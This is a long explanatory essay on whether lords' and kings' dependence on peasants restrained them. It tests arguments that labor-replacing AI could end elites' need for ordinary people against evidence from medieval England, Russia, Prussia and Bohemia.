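# Rulers' historical need for peasants, and the argument that AI would end elites' need for ordinary people

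## What rulers took from peasants, and how the argument about AI uses it

A peasant is a small farmer who works the land mainly to feed his own household. Most people were peasants for most of recorded history, and the historian Bret Devereaux estimates in *Life, Work, Death and the Peasant, Part IVc* that peasant farmers make up a majority of all humans who have ever lived. Lords, churches and kings lived on the grain, money and labor that peasant households handed over, and sometimes took their sons for the army.

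Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) think that this kind of dependence has always protected ordinary people, and that AI could end it. They argue that rulers who need their subjects have to limit how badly they treat them, and that rulers with machines that farm, build, fight and keep the accounts would not have that reason for restraint. Two texts from early 2025 set out the argument at length. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) worry that states and companies will stop investing in people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, worry that humans will slowly lose influence over economies, cultures and governments.

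Neither text is about peasants. But if needing people leads elites to treat them decently, it should have done so for peasants, because few elites have depended on a class of people as completely as lords depended on the people who grew their food.

### What peasants owed

Rent arose because most peasant families had less land than they could work and large landowners had more. In Saint-Thibéry, a village in southern France, the median household in 1460 held about 3 acres. Devereaux estimates that even a small family could work about 30. On just under 4 acres, the same family would grow between 27 and 64 percent of what it needed to survive, so it also had to farm someone else's land, usually splitting the crop with the owner.

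The share varied widely. Half and half was so common in Europe that the French and Italian words for a sharecropper, *métayer* and *mezzadro*, mean "halver". Devereaux also reports a sample of modern but largely non-industrial farming arrangements. Tenants who brought only their labor typically kept 18.75 percent of the harvest, while the one tenant who supplied everything except the land kept 81.25 percent. The sample includes no medieval manors, so the exact figures don't transfer, but the pattern probably does. Landlord and tenant needed each other in every one of these deals, yet the tenant's share differed greatly from one to another.

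Many peasants also owed work. Serfdom was a legal status that tied peasants to a lord's estate and obliged them to pay or work for him. On a heavily burdened medieval manor, a serf household might owe two or three days of work a week on the lord's own fields, with extra days at harvest. Serfs also paid smaller fees, such as those for marrying off a daughter or taking over a dead father's plot. Kings added taxes and levies (demands that subjects supply soldiers).

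Who collected all this depended on the kind of rule. Under feudal lordship, local landholders held most of the power over peasants. Kings granted land to lords in return for armed service, and the lords held their own courts and collected their own dues. Feudal armies relied mainly on mounted warriors. Peasants fought too, but they contributed to war mainly by feeding these warriors. Medieval historians disagree about whether "feudalism" is a useful word, but writers on AI use it loosely for the whole arrangement.

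Under absolute monarchy, the king claimed final authority over law and taxation and backed that claim with paid officials and a standing army. France under Louis XIV is the usual example, and Russia under Peter the Great is another. Lords remained, so a French peasant in 1700 might owe dues to his lord, a tithe to the church and a direct tax to the king, the *taille*, which most nobles escaped. In Russia, Peter began in 1705 to demand roughly one recruit from every twenty households, and the recruit served for life. So an absolute king needed commoners in more ways than a feudal lord did, for taxes and soldiers as well as harvests.

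### Need and leverage

Leverage is the ability to win better terms because one's refusal, flight or revolt would harm the other side. It is different from being needed, though the two are easy to confuse.

Suppose a plot yields 10 units of grain a year, and the tenant who works it needs 6 to live. The lord can take 4. If he takes more, the tenant starves and there is no harvest next year.

Now suppose a neighboring lord who is short of workers would leave the tenant 8, and moving costs 1. The tenant's exit option, the best living he could get by leaving after the cost and risk of the move, is 7. The first lord has to match that, so he can take only 3. The tenant keeps one more unit than before because he could leave, even if he never does.

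The lord may gain more by making it harder for the tenant to leave than by taking less. If a law raises the cost of moving to 3, say with fines for runaways, the tenant's exit option drops to 5, which is less than the tenant needs to live. The lord can then take 4 again. If enforcing the law costs him 0.5, he keeps 3.5, which is still more than the 3 he would get without it. Coercion is the use of law or force to make people work or pay on terms they would otherwise refuse, and in this example the lord gains from it as long as enforcement costs him less than 1.

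Finally, suppose that sheep on the same plot would earn the lord 5 without a tenant. That is more than the tenant could pay even if he handed over everything above bare survival, so the lord evicts him. The sheep are a substitute, meaning something that gives a ruler revenue, work or armed force without the people who used to supply it.

Suppose a tenant produces 10 and needs 6. The lord must let him keep at least 6, or more if he could get more by leaving, and can take at most the rest. The lord keeps the tenant only while that maximum, minus the cost of enforcement, is more than he would get from a substitute.

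Until the sheep arrive, the lord always needs a tenant to get a harvest, yet the tenant's living goes from 6 to 7 and back to 6. By itself, that need provides only a floor, because a lord who wants a harvest next year has a reason to keep a tenant alive to bring it in, though not necessarily the current one. If landless families are waiting for a plot, he can let one tenant starve and install another. The extra unit came from the exit option, and the lord could take that unit back by law. Tenants might also win it through coordination, the ability of many people to refuse or resist together, since a lord who can replace one tenant may not be able to replace forty in harvest week.

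### The argument about AI

Stripped down, the argument has three premises:

1. Rulers have needed commoners for revenue, work and armed force.
2. That need has restrained how badly rulers treat them.
3. Labor-replacing AI, meaning AI (with robots where necessary) that does nearly all paid work better or more cheaply than people, removes the need.

So the restraint goes too, unless something else holds it in place.

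Hardly anyone disputes that rulers needed commoners. The history of peasants can't settle the forecast that AI will replace nearly all human labor, but it bears on the claim that needing commoners restrained rulers. The two main texts give different accounts of how that restraint works.

Drago and Laine argue that powerful actors, by which they mean large organizations such as states and corporations, care about ordinary people because people yield a return, through taxes or profits, and because they affect whether the powerful stay in power, through votes or credible threats. A state that lives on taxing a varied economy gets richer when its citizens become more productive, so it pays for schools, roads, courts and some sort of safety net. Citizens with schooling and money can then demand more. In their argument, labor-replacing AI breaks this loop because the state can collect its revenue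 from companies that run on AI, and it gets no return from educating a child who will never earn a taxable wage. In their example, parents may well go on wanting human teachers, but that doesn't help if the people with the money have no reason to fund the school.

Their main evidence is the rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil rather than on taxing its people. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average country in the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies. They suggest that a shift toward an oil state's heavy reliance on one source of revenue would be a sign that the curse was taking hold. They don't treat the outcome as certain, since Norway has oil and looks after its citizens, and they grant that cultures and institutions are slow to change.

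On this account, people do well when rulers need them to be skilled and reasonably free. A ruler who needs only their physical labor has far less reason to spend anything on them. The mechanism explains why a ruler would educate an engineer, but it does much less to explain why he would be gentle with a plowman, whose work a lord could have without paying for schools.

Kulveit and colleagues start from a broader dependence, which would also cover an unschooled population. They argue that societies serve human interests partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because nothing runs without human labor and cooperation. This second reason is easy to overlook, since nobody has ever seen a society without that dependence. A state that taxes its citizens, they argue, has to keep them productive. A state that draws its police and soldiers from the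 population cannot harm that population too much, or the soldiers may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Soldiers can also refuse particular orders, and officials and judges use their own discretion in applying the law. For the history, they draw on Charles Tilly, who tied responsive institutions to rulers' reliance on their subjects, and Margaret Levi, who stressed how much tax collection depends on voluntary compliance.

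In the example of the plot, the 0.5 that the lord spends on enforcement includes the soldiers and officials. Enforcement has always needed people, and they may have cousins among the tenants. AI could enforce the lord's orders cheaply and obediently. It would therefore raise what the lord can earn without the tenant and also cut the cost of controlling the tenant if the lord still needs him. An evicted tenant is in much less trouble when only one lord keeps sheep, because he can go to another lord, but he has nowhere to go if the neighboring lords buy the same machines.

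That leaves revolt, the one form of leverage people can have without being useful. Drago and Laine accept that some oil-rich autocrats have built welfare states because they feared an uprising, but give three reasons not to count on this: the incentive to neglect people remains, a ruler can take back his concessions, and a state with AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could spot and defeat nearly any serious threat. Kulveit and colleagues likewise think a state with advanced enough AI might shut down unrest before it could exert any pressure.

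In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho argues that European elites of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries gave up wealth and power to prevent riots and strikes, which threatened their safety and also stopped the factories. In his worst case, AI weakens strikes by replacing the strikers, and weakens riots by helping governments suppress dissent or by keeping people at home in virtual worlds. He presents this as a scenario to guard against, not as a forecast.

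### How far back the claim reaches

All of this concerns states with tax offices, schools and police. The same writers extend surprisingly little of it to lords and peasants.

The most quotable version of the argument comes from David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with five others. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he told the 80,000 Hours podcast in January 2026. Duvenaud applies this to the West over the last 200 or 300 years, a period that leaves out medieval peasants. In that time, he says, freedom and private property turned out to be the best way to produce growth. His host, Rob Wiblin, adds that for most of history most people had very little control over their government, and that liberal democracy is an aberration that appeared around the time of the Industrial Revolution.

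Duvenaud's maxim also fits poorly with one of his own examples. He mentions North Korea as a country whose people plainly have almost no say in how it is run, yet its rulers need farmers, workers and soldiers as other rulers do. The maxim can still hold as a claim about a minimum, but that minimum is then very low. His comparison from before the industrial age is with the English aristocracy rather than peasants. He likens future humans to these aristocrats, who owned the land and had the connections but still missed out on most of the new industrial wealth.

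Drago and Laine mention feudalism several times but never say that peasants had leverage over lords. They compare feudal rank, which people traced to an ancestor's part in a battle, to a future in which status depends on who held what when AI took over. They say the feudal underclass "mostly accepted their world order" because of its culture, and they expect a future underclass to do the same. Drawing on the historian Ian Morris, they contrast the steep hierarchies of farming societies with industrial states, which came to need educated workers and open markets. They also briefly describe the pre-industrial economy as one in which land was scarce and labor earned a subsistence wage. As with the tenant's 6, lords needed the labor, and the laborer got enough to live on.

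Drago and Laine come closest to crediting need with more than this in a passage about weapons before feudalism. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot warriors could carry it, and they held power. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of ordinary men. Massed infantry replaced the chariots, power spread out, and economic inequality fell. Drago and Laine take the case from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 study of how competition shapes states. The case supports the idea that rulers who need many soldiers have to share more. But the same reasoning would predict poor terms for peasants in an age of expensive armored horsemen, a conclusion they don't draw.

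Drago's earlier essay, also called *The Intelligence Curse* but published by him alone, was blunter. In it he quotes Laine, who says the winning strategy under feudalism was to build "an extractive upper class to rule over a population of illiterate peasants" and spend much of the proceeds on war. The April 2025 text leaves this sentence out. Drago used it to show that modern states, unlike feudal ones, need skilled citizens. But the peasants it describes are both needed and badly treated, which is close to the opposite of the claim that being needed protected them.

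Kulveit and colleagues never mention feudalism or peasants, even in the appendix, but some of their claims are broad enough to cover both. They describe the possibility of protest or revolution as a check that has shaped societies "for millennia". Because even the most abhorrent systems of the past relied on people, they argue, those people kept some influence, and the systems eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic needs. The paper offers no medieval case in support, unless its citation of Tilly, whose book begins in the year 990, counts as one.

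Of the academic texts, Carvalho's makes the most explicit historical claim. He writes that capital and labor have depended on each other throughout history, and that AI could end this. His one substantial remark about feudalism complicates the claim. He attributes feudal safety nets to communal insurance and *noblesse oblige* (the duty of the high-born to look after those below them), and says they vanished when feudalism gave way to industry. But factory owners needed workers about as much as lords had needed peasants, so if need had sustained the old protections, it is hard to see why they disappeared. He writes that protection returned as the welfare state, after the threat of socialist revolution had frightened Western governments.

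"Even the feudal lord needed peasants, clerks, smiths and soldiers," Susanthika S and Loganathan S write in *AI oligarchy could break democracy's old bargain*, a Policy Circle commentary on Carvalho's paper. They add that power was unequal, but rulers and owners could not dispense with human labor. They are surely right about that need. But the gains they say ordinary people got from being needed are public schools, public hospitals, welfare states and universal suffrage, which all date from the industrial age. Historians have long argued over what, if anything, feudal peasants gained from being needed.

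## The view that being needed gave peasants bargaining power

The best evidence that peasants gained something comes from England after the Black Death, when lords suddenly had far fewer people to choose from. The plague arrived in 1348 and killed around half the population, according to Bailey (2025) in *The implementation of national labour legislation in England after the Black Death*. *(In-kind) Wages and labour relations in the Middle Ages* (Claridge, Delabastita and Gibbs, 2024) gives a range of 45 to 65 percent. The plague kept returning, and Bailey thinks England's population fell from about 5.5 million in the mid-1340s to about 2.5 million thirty years later, while the amount of land available to farm stayed the same.

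### Labor after the plague

Before the plague reached England in 1348, there were more workers than jobs. Wages were low, many people found paid work only occasionally, and a lord who lost a tenant could usually find another. After the plague, farms stood empty and lords worried about getting the harvest in.

Edward III's government reacted within months, issuing the Ordinance of Labourers in June 1349 while people were still dying. Parliament reinforced it with the Statute of Labourers in February 1351. Together, the two laws froze wages at pre-plague rates, favored yearly contracts over daily hiring, required able-bodied people without work to take jobs, and barred workers from leaving home for a job elsewhere if there was work locally. Offenders faced fines, the stocks or prison. The lord in the worked example did the same thing when he made leaving harder instead of matching his neighbor's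 offer.

Unlike in the example, the law mostly failed in England. It had some success in the early 1350s, when communities could use the fines to reduce their own tax bills. The crown withdrew that incentive later in the decade, and in 1361 the plague returned. A carpenter's daily wage rose from 3 pence in the early 1340s to 4.3 pence by the early 1370s, and Bailey finds that wage rates in general rose by over half.

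Bailey puts much of the failure down to weak enforcement. The crown had very few paid officials, so it relied on unpaid jurors and constables to report their neighbors. Lords also had their own courts. Bailey checked the records of eight manors, most of them held by powerful landlords who hired a lot of labor. Seven of the eight courts brought no public cases under the statute between 1350 and 1400. The eighth fined 13 people for leaving at harvest time, 11 of them on one occasion. Royal justices enforced the statute more actively, and in 1352 they raised more than £84 in fines in the town of Colchester. Yet Colchester's own court heard only five such cases in the twelve years Bailey sampled.

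Employers also competed with each other for workers. In a sample of 983 lawsuits under the labor laws between 1355 and 1375, more than a third accused another employer of keeping a worker who had walked out on the plaintiff. Many lords paid above the legal rate and provided extra food and drink.

How much workers gained is less certain than it once seemed. In the economic historian Gregory Clark's series of day wages, real farm pay in the fifteenth century was about 64 percent above its pre-plague level. But yearly income also depends on how many days people worked, so Humphries and Weisdorf, in *Unreal Wages?*, built their series from yearly contracts instead. Claridge and colleagues studied the *famuli*, the hired workers who ran lords' own farms and took much of their pay in grain. These workers' total pay, including grain, stayed roughly flat for two decades after the plague and rose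 sharply only from the 1370s.

Claridge and colleagues attribute the delay to the value of grain wages as insurance, the shortage of better jobs elsewhere, and the lords' power to hold pay down. All of these weakened toward the end of the century. Workers increasingly got cash, and the clerks who kept the accounts began to list them by name.

In a later paper, *The Commercialization of Labour Markets* (2025), Claridge, Delabastita and Gibbs compared weekly pay across several hundred manorial accounts. They found that pay for most of the core, year-round workers changed little over the whole fourteenth century, while pay for some jobs on the margins rose steeply. This is hard to reconcile fully with the sharp rise in their first paper, though the two measure pay differently. In *The Wages of Women in England, 1260–1850*, Humphries and Weisdorf also conclude that women servants, who worked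 on yearly contracts, did not share in the supposed golden age.

Land became cheaper too, and this probably mattered more to a peasant with a farm. Lords rented out empty holdings for cash, often without the old labor services, and a serf whose lord refused such terms could slip away to a manor where nobody asked about his status. By 1500 serfdom had nearly vanished from England, although Parliament never abolished it. Historians still disagree about why. An older school, led by Rodney Hilton, stressed conflict between lords and peasants. Others give more weight to the market, including Bailey in *The Decline of Serfdom in Late Medieval England*, which draws on court rolls from 38 manors. Claridge and colleagues argue that both mattered, because a shortage of workers raises pay only once employers can no longer act together to stop it.

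Lords also needed laborers in 1340, when laborers were poor and serfdom was secure, so this history does not prove that being needed protects people. The plague improved laborers' position by making them scarce and giving them somewhere better to go. They got around the labor statute, but they still had no part in government. A third of the parliaments held between 1351 and 1400 discussed the labor laws, and the men who sat in them were landowners, merchants and other employers.

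### Revolt and quiet resistance

They did try to make themselves heard in 1381. The previous year the crown had imposed its third poll tax in four years, at 12 pence for every adult, rich or poor. At Bailey's rates that was nearly three days' pay for a carpenter. Many people evaded the tax, and in March 1381 the government sent out commissioners to make them pay. According to *About the revolt*, by the research project The People of 1381, men in Essex attacked royal justices with bows and arrows at the end of May. Within two weeks rebels from Essex and Kent were in London, where they destroyed the palace of the king's uncle and beheaded the Archbishop of Canterbury.

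Taxes set off the revolt, but the rebels' demands went well beyond taxes. They wanted to pay flat money rents instead of owing labor services. *Peasants' Revolt* (Cartwright, 2020) also lists an end to serfdom and to the cap on wages, and a redistribution of the Church's wealth. These demands were mostly about the terms on which peasants worked and held land. The rebels also wanted the king to remove advisers they thought treacherous. That demand was political, but it fell far short of asking for seats in Parliament.

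Many of the rebels were not poor, and many weren't peasants. They included craftsmen, priests, townspeople, and tenants with land who held offices on their manors. This mix of people probably made coordination easier. In *How medieval revolts help us understand modern mass protest*, Prescott, Bell and colleagues, who include historians from the project, argue that risings develop when many separate grievances combine and the people who hold them come to see themselves as one group.

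On June 14 Richard II, then fourteen, met the rebels at Mile End and gave them letters freeing them from serfdom. The next day, at Smithfield, the mayor of London killed the rebel leader Wat Tyler, and the king led the crowd away. The crown then cancelled the letters. According to the Marxists Internet Archive's *The Peasants Revolt 1381*, Parliament declared the letters void because its members had never freely agreed to them. Royal forces and judges killed many rebels before a general pardon in November.

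After the revolt of 1381, no English government levied another poll tax for nearly 300 years. The People of 1381 calls the revolt's effect on the decline of serfdom unclear. Serfdom was already declining, and it is hard to tell whether fear made landlords give way sooner than a shortage of tenants alone would have.

In *French Rural History* (1966), which began as lectures in 1929, the French historian Marc Bloch wrote that peasant revolts like these were as natural to the lord's estate as strikes are to large-scale capitalism. The comparison fits refusals to pay or work, since those hurt a lord only as long as he needs the money or the labor. It fits the violence less well, since a crowd that can burn a palace is dangerous whether or not the owner needs its work. Bloch thought the great insurrections nearly always failed, and that villages gained more by stubborn, silent struggle over many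 years.

The political scientist James Scott built a theory on that second kind of struggle in *Everyday forms of peasant resistance* (2012), a reissue of a 1986 article. Such struggle includes working slowly, pilfering, playing stupid, hiding from the tax collector, deserting from the army and running away. None of it needs a leader or a plan, so it suits people who live far apart and can't organize safely. In one of Scott's examples, from France in the 1790s, conscripts went home or never left, some cut off fingers to avoid service, and whole districts covered for them. If enough people behave like this, a ruler has to change the policy, reward people for obeying it, or spend more on force.

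Scott warned against romanticizing these tactics, which he thought rarely did more than slightly reduce the exploitation peasants faced. He was even more pessimistic about open revolts, which rulers nearly always crushed, and about successful revolutions, which tended to leave peasants under a more coercive state.

He also saw what happened to peasants when their landlords stopped needing them, while living in a Malaysian rice village of 74 households from 1978 to 1980. Until 1975 the richer farmers had more land than they could work themselves, so they kept on good terms with the poor by holding feasts, giving small loans and gifts, adding charitable bonuses to harvest pay, and being polite. Then combine harvesters arrived. By 1980 they were cutting about 80 percent of the region's rice, and income from paid work in the rice fields had fallen by nearly half. Villagers remarked on how far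 the feasts, charity and courtesy had declined.

This is very direct evidence for the argument's historical premise, though it comes from one village. The poor had benefited from being needed, and they lost that benefit when the machines came. But they had never had much. The better-off villagers ran local politics before and after the machines came, and in 1979 the poorer half of the village owned only 3 percent of its rice land.

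### Taxes

A king who wants money faces a version of the lord's problem, and several scholars have argued that it pushed kings to make concessions. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), Charles Tilly compared governments with protection rackets, in which the same people create a danger and charge for shielding others from it. European rulers needed men, food, weapons and money for their wars, and the people who had these things often refused to hand them over. Where ordinary people resisted hard, Tilly argued, rulers placated them with guarantees of rights, courts of appeal and representative bodies. In his account, rulers made concessions because people resisted their demands, and the rulers' need explains only why that resistance hurt them.

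In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), Margaret Levi used the term "quasi-voluntary compliance" for paying taxes without being directly forced to. People choose to pay because they think the ruler will keep his side of the bargain and that others are paying too, though they also know he punishes some of those who don't. If they stop believing either, the ruler has to pursue them individually, which is expensive. The poll tax of 1380 seems to be an example. The poor thought it unfair, the war with France was going badly, and the crown set off a revolt when it sent commissioners after the people who hadn't paid.

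A ruler has reason to make concessions to taxpayers, but Bates and Lien (1985) argue in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government* that rulers will offer the best bargains to people who can move their assets. As an invented example, suppose a merchant has goods worth 100. If the king takes 10 percent, all the goods stay and he gets 10. If he takes 30 percent, the merchant ships most of them abroad, only 30 remain, and the king gets 9. If he keeps the 30 percent tax but adopts a trade policy the merchant likes, and 80 remain, he gets 24, so he gains by letting the merchant influence policy. A farmer with land worth 100 can't move it, so the king can take 30 without conceding anything.

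Bates and Lien had the rise of Western Europe's parliaments in mind, but movable wealth can't fully explain it, because most medieval wealth was land and the great nobles held much of it. Nobles had a reason to attend and argue where kings taxed them, and less reason to maintain an assembly where they escaped tax, as most French nobles escaped the *taille*. Under either explanation, peasants had little bargaining power, although they paid a great deal of tax. Sweden is an exception because its parliament had a separate chamber for peasants, but that chamber excluded the tenants of nobles.

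The model does help explain the English case. Peasants, unlike their land, could move, and after 1348 that ability was suddenly worth a lot.

Peasants could still get protection without representation. Hilton Root found this in *Peasants and King in Burgundy* (1987), a study of villages in eastern France under the absolute monarchy. The crown held each village jointly responsible for its taxes, so a village that had lost its common land, or was deep in debt, was a bad taxpayer. To protect the king's revenue from lords who wanted the same harvest, royal officials from the 1660s helped villages recover commons they had sold, made it harder to sell any more, and let villages take their lords to court.

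This was a real legal gain for the villagers, but it came with supervision. A village needed permission from the king's provincial official to borrow or start a lawsuit, and no one in Burgundy asked the villagers how high the tax should be.

### Soldiers

Prussia's kings had a similar reason to protect peasants, who supplied recruits as well as taxes. Under the system Frederick William I set up in 1733, each regiment recruited from its own district, and trained men spent most of the year at home on the farm. When a noble added a peasant farm to his own estate, the king lost a household that had supplied soldiers, and often its taxes too, because noble land in much of the kingdom paid little or no tax. The kings banned the practice, and in 1749 Frederick II imposed fines for it.

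The ban protected peasant holdings more than the families who worked them. A lord could still replace one family with another, as long as somebody worked the holding, and most of these peasants stayed bound to the estate. In 1763 Frederick ordered an end to serfdom in the province of Pomerania, but he backed down when the landowners objected. He needed peasants as soldiers, but he also needed nobles as officers, and the nobles were much better placed to press their objections.

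A more ambitious claim about soldiers is that armies of common infantrymen lead to political rights for common people. The 2026 essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* repeats a standard version of it. Armored horsemen, who take years to train, suited aristocracies. Guns then made large numbers of ordinary men useful in war, a knight in his castle could no longer count on putting down a revolt, and democracy spread. The essay's worry is that robot soldiers will undo this, since they will follow orders that human soldiers would refuse. One commenter doubts it, arguing that no number of robots can hold a mine or a city against a hostile population. But the commenter makes a large exception for rulers willing to kill or expel the inhabitants.

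The historical argument doesn't fit the dates well. Another commenter points out that archers, pikemen and guns were challenging cavalry from about 1200 and had clearly succeeded by 1500, and asks why democracy hadn't appeared by then. Napoleon's army, which the essay uses as an example of mass infantry, also served an emperor.

A third commenter argues instead that interchangeable, barely trained peasants win nothing by fighting, and that rights go to soldiers who are skilled, own some property, and are numerous enough that a ruler has to find out what they want. The commenter's example is the heavy infantry of ancient Athens, who were also its voters. Someone else adds the rowers of the Athenian navy, who were poorer but hard to replace because the ships depended on trained crews.

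I think the objection is closer to the truth than the original claim.

A ruler has little reason to bargain with conscripts he can replace. Peter the Great's recruits served for life and gained no vote, and Prussia filled one of the best armies in Europe with serfs conscripted through its canton system.

Switzerland is the best case for the view that being needed gave peasants bargaining power. From the fourteenth century its peasants and townsmen beat armies of knights on foot, and in several rural cantons the men who fought also governed through open assemblies. Acemoglu and Robinson (2017), in *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States*, compare it with Prussia, which had similar feudal roots and also faced wars but became an autocracy. They trace the difference to existing conditions in Switzerland, where peasants were freer, cities were independent, and the Black Death seems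 to have weakened the elites further. Swiss peasants already belonged to communes when they took up arms, whereas Prussian peasants were under landlords. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a threat of war can strengthen both the state and the people when the two are evenly matched, but it can also lead to despotism, so they think theories like Tilly's have limited explanatory power.

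## The view that being needed mostly brought peasants coercion

A ruler who needs people and fears losing them can offer better terms or forbid them to leave. English lords and parliaments tried to stop peasants from leaving after the Black Death and mostly failed, but in Russia it worked. Russian peasants were free in 1550 but serfs a hundred years later, even though land was plentiful and landowners were competing fiercely for tenants. Several economists think the peasants lost their freedom because of that competition.

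### Free land and unfree peasants

Evsey Domar's *The Causes of Slavery* (1969, published in a journal in 1970) built a general theory on the Russian case. Domar took the history from the Russian historian Vasily Kliuchevsky. Moscow fought Poland-Lithuania and Sweden in 50 of the 103 years after 1492, and the Crimean Tatars almost continuously. Taxes couldn't pay for armies on that scale, so the government gave its military servicemen land and left them to live off the peasants who worked it. From 1552, Russia's conquest of the Volga opened up better soil, and peasants left the center in large numbers. Magnates lured others away with privileges and protection. The servicemen wanted the government to stop peasants from moving, and it gradually did so.

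In the worked example, a plot yields 10 units to a family that needs 6. If good land is free, the family can farm for itself and keep all 10. A landowner would have to offer the family at least 10 to work for him, which would leave him nothing. If the government reserves all land for landowners, the family has to work for one of them, but landowners who are short of tenants will bid against each other until the family gets nearly 10 again. If the government also forbids the family to move, the bidding stops, and the landowner can take the 4 units the family doesn't need.

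Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can't all exist together, though any two of them can. The American North had free land and free farmers, and few people there could live on farm rents. Russia had free land and a landowning class, so its peasants lost their freedom. Where land is scarce, landowners can live well off free tenants, because the tenants compete for plots and so stay poor. Domar argued that owning people then becomes pointless, since a free man with no better choice costs little more than a serf.

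Domar's theory is nearly the reverse of the claim that being needed protects people. But he acknowledged that free land produces free farmers unless a government steps in, and that he couldn't explain when governments do. He also admitted that his hypothesis was of little value for England after 1348, where labor became scarce but serfdom still died out. He guessed that English landowners couldn't unite because those who had lost the most tenants stood to gain if peasants could move.

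### The two sides of the Elbe

The historian Robert Brenner centered his argument in *Agrarian class structure and economic development in pre-industrial Europe* (1976) on this kind of mismatch. Europe's population fell in the late Middle Ages, both east and west of the Elbe, a river in eastern Germany. By 1500 almost all peasants in western Europe were free, but east of the river, in Brandenburg, Pomerania, East Prussia and Poland, lords were forcing into serfdom a peasantry that had been among the freest in Europe.

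Historians had argued that peasants in western Europe gained freedom because they were scarce enough to demand it, and that lords in the east tied peasants down because they were losing tenants. Brenner pointed out that both explanations start from the same scarcity. It gave peasants everywhere a reason to demand freedom and lords a reason to resist, so he concluded that the result "obviously came down to a question of power, indeed of force". Catalan lords spent decades passing laws restricting peasants' movement, and seemed likely to win. But the peasants raised armies, and in 1486, after years of war, they won their personal freedom and permanent rights to their land, including the vacant farms they had taken over.

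Brenner traced the difference in power mainly to how villages were organized. In western Germany, peasants had to cooperate to manage common pastures and fields, and they used the same organization against their lords. Village by village, they won fixed rents and inheritance rights, and often replaced the lord's appointed mayor with magistrates they elected. They got these gains written into charters. Many western villages also had two or more lords, which gave the peasants more freedom to act.

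Eastern villages were newer. Landlords had led the region's settlement and laid out the fields in large separate strips, and each village usually had a single lord. Few villages had common land to defend, and Brenner found few charters in the region. The official who ran the village was generally still the lord's agent or had inherited his post.

He also tried to rule out the obvious alternative explanations, towns and grain exports. Towns are the usual explanation for western freedom, but few regions had even a tenth of their people in towns, guilds kept newcomers out of the trades, and the Catalan peasants won without much urban help. Grain exports enriched eastern lords, but in the grain country of northwestern Germany, peasants gained control of the trade.

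M. M. Postan, whose population theory Brenner was criticizing, replied with John Hatcher that the essentials of Brenner's argument had been made many times before. Duchesne (2001), in *Robert Brenner on political accumulation and the transition to capitalism*, reports that complaint and thinks it partly true. His own objection concerns Brenner's later work, which stressed how lords built up land and armed force against rival lords. Duchesne argues that this makes war among lords, rather than their struggle with peasants, the driving force of feudal society. Specialists on Germany have also questioned whether eastern villages were as weak as Brenner claimed.

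Duchesne's point is compatible with the Russian story, in which the state bound peasants in order to support soldiers. It does less to undermine Brenner's comparison, because western lords also fought wars and still lost their serfs. A more serious problem for the comparison is that equal population losses may not have put equal economic pressure on lords and peasants in the two regions.

### When scarcity leads to coercion

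Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011) presents a model in which labor scarcity can either increase or reduce coercion. An employer meets a worker, chooses an amount of coercion, *g*, and offers terms. Coercion includes guards, confiscated papers, judges who favor the employer, and anything else that makes refusing worse for the worker. A worker who refuses ends up with ū − *g*, where ū is the living available elsewhere. A worker who accepts decides how hard to work. Harder work makes success more likely, and the employer pays a wage only if the work succeeds.

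Each unit of coercion lets the employer cut that wage by one unit, because the worker has less to gain by refusing. This saves more when the worker succeeds often, because the employer then pays the wage more often. Suppose *g* units of coercion cost the employer *g*²/2. If the work succeeds with probability *a*, he saves an average of *a* × *g* in wages, and he does best by setting *g* equal to *a*. He uses 0.5 units of coercion on a worker who succeeds half the time, and 0.8 on one who succeeds 80% of the time.

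In this model, anything that makes a worker's effort more valuable to the employer also brings more coercion. A coerced worker is therefore worse off under a more productive employer, and has a reason to avoid learning skills useful only to that employer. The link that Drago and Laine draw between useful skills and better treatment may not hold for coerced workers.

A shortage of workers affects coercion in two opposing ways. Fewer workers produce less grain, so its price rises, each worker's effort is worth more, and employers use more coercion. But the shortage also raises wages in towns and on free farms. Effort then costs the employer more, so he settles for less of it and has less use for coercion. Coercion rises if the shortage adds more to the value of what the worker produces than to the wage he could earn elsewhere.

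What the worker could get elsewhere, ū, also depends on how other employers behave. Let γ be the chance that a runaway ends up with another coercive employer, *G* the average level of coercion, and ũ the wage in free work. Then ū = ũ − [γ/(1 − γ)]*G*. An extra unit of coercion throughout the region lowers ū by one unit if γ is 0.5 and by four if γ is 0.8. A serf surrounded by coercive estates therefore gains little from running away, even if those estates badly need workers.

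Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer this as a possible answer to Brenner. In the west, the plague may have greatly improved what peasants could get by leaving. In the east, western Europe's demand for grain kept up the value of serf labor, while towns were too few and weak to offer much escape. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why peasants who grew grain in northwestern Germany were free. The model also assumes that employers can use force and don't compete for workers. It can explain how much coercion a lord would want once he has that power, but Brenner was asking how eastern lords got it.

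### A test on Bohemian villages

*Was Domar Right?* (Klein and Ogilvie 2017) tested the theory in a single country, where all lords had the same legal powers. Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, had serfdom until 1781 and forced labor until 1848. A tax register of 1757 listed almost every village's land, households and labor dues, and state officials had visited the villages to check the landlords' reports. Klein and Ogilvie studied 11,349 villages, after dropping 321 with no information on labor dues. The average village had 13 or 14 households and owed its lord 27 days of human labor a week, or about two days per household. About 16 percent of the villages owed no labor, but their residents still owed other dues and couldn't move freely.

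Klein and Ogilvie found that villages with more land per household, where labor was scarcer, owed more forced labor. They adjusted for village size, location, nearby towns, the type of lord and differences between estates. In the three-quarters of villages with less than about 12 hectares per household, 10 percent more land per household went with roughly 2 to 3.4 percent more human labor owed. The effect was about three times as large when they also counted the work of draft animals.

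In a column on the same research, *Labour Scarcity and Labour Coercion*, Klein and Ogilvie report that being near large towns had almost no effect on forced labor, and that the few measurable effects were increases. Bohemian towns also restricted rural crafts that competed with their own citizens. These findings fit the idea that eastern serfs had nowhere good to go.

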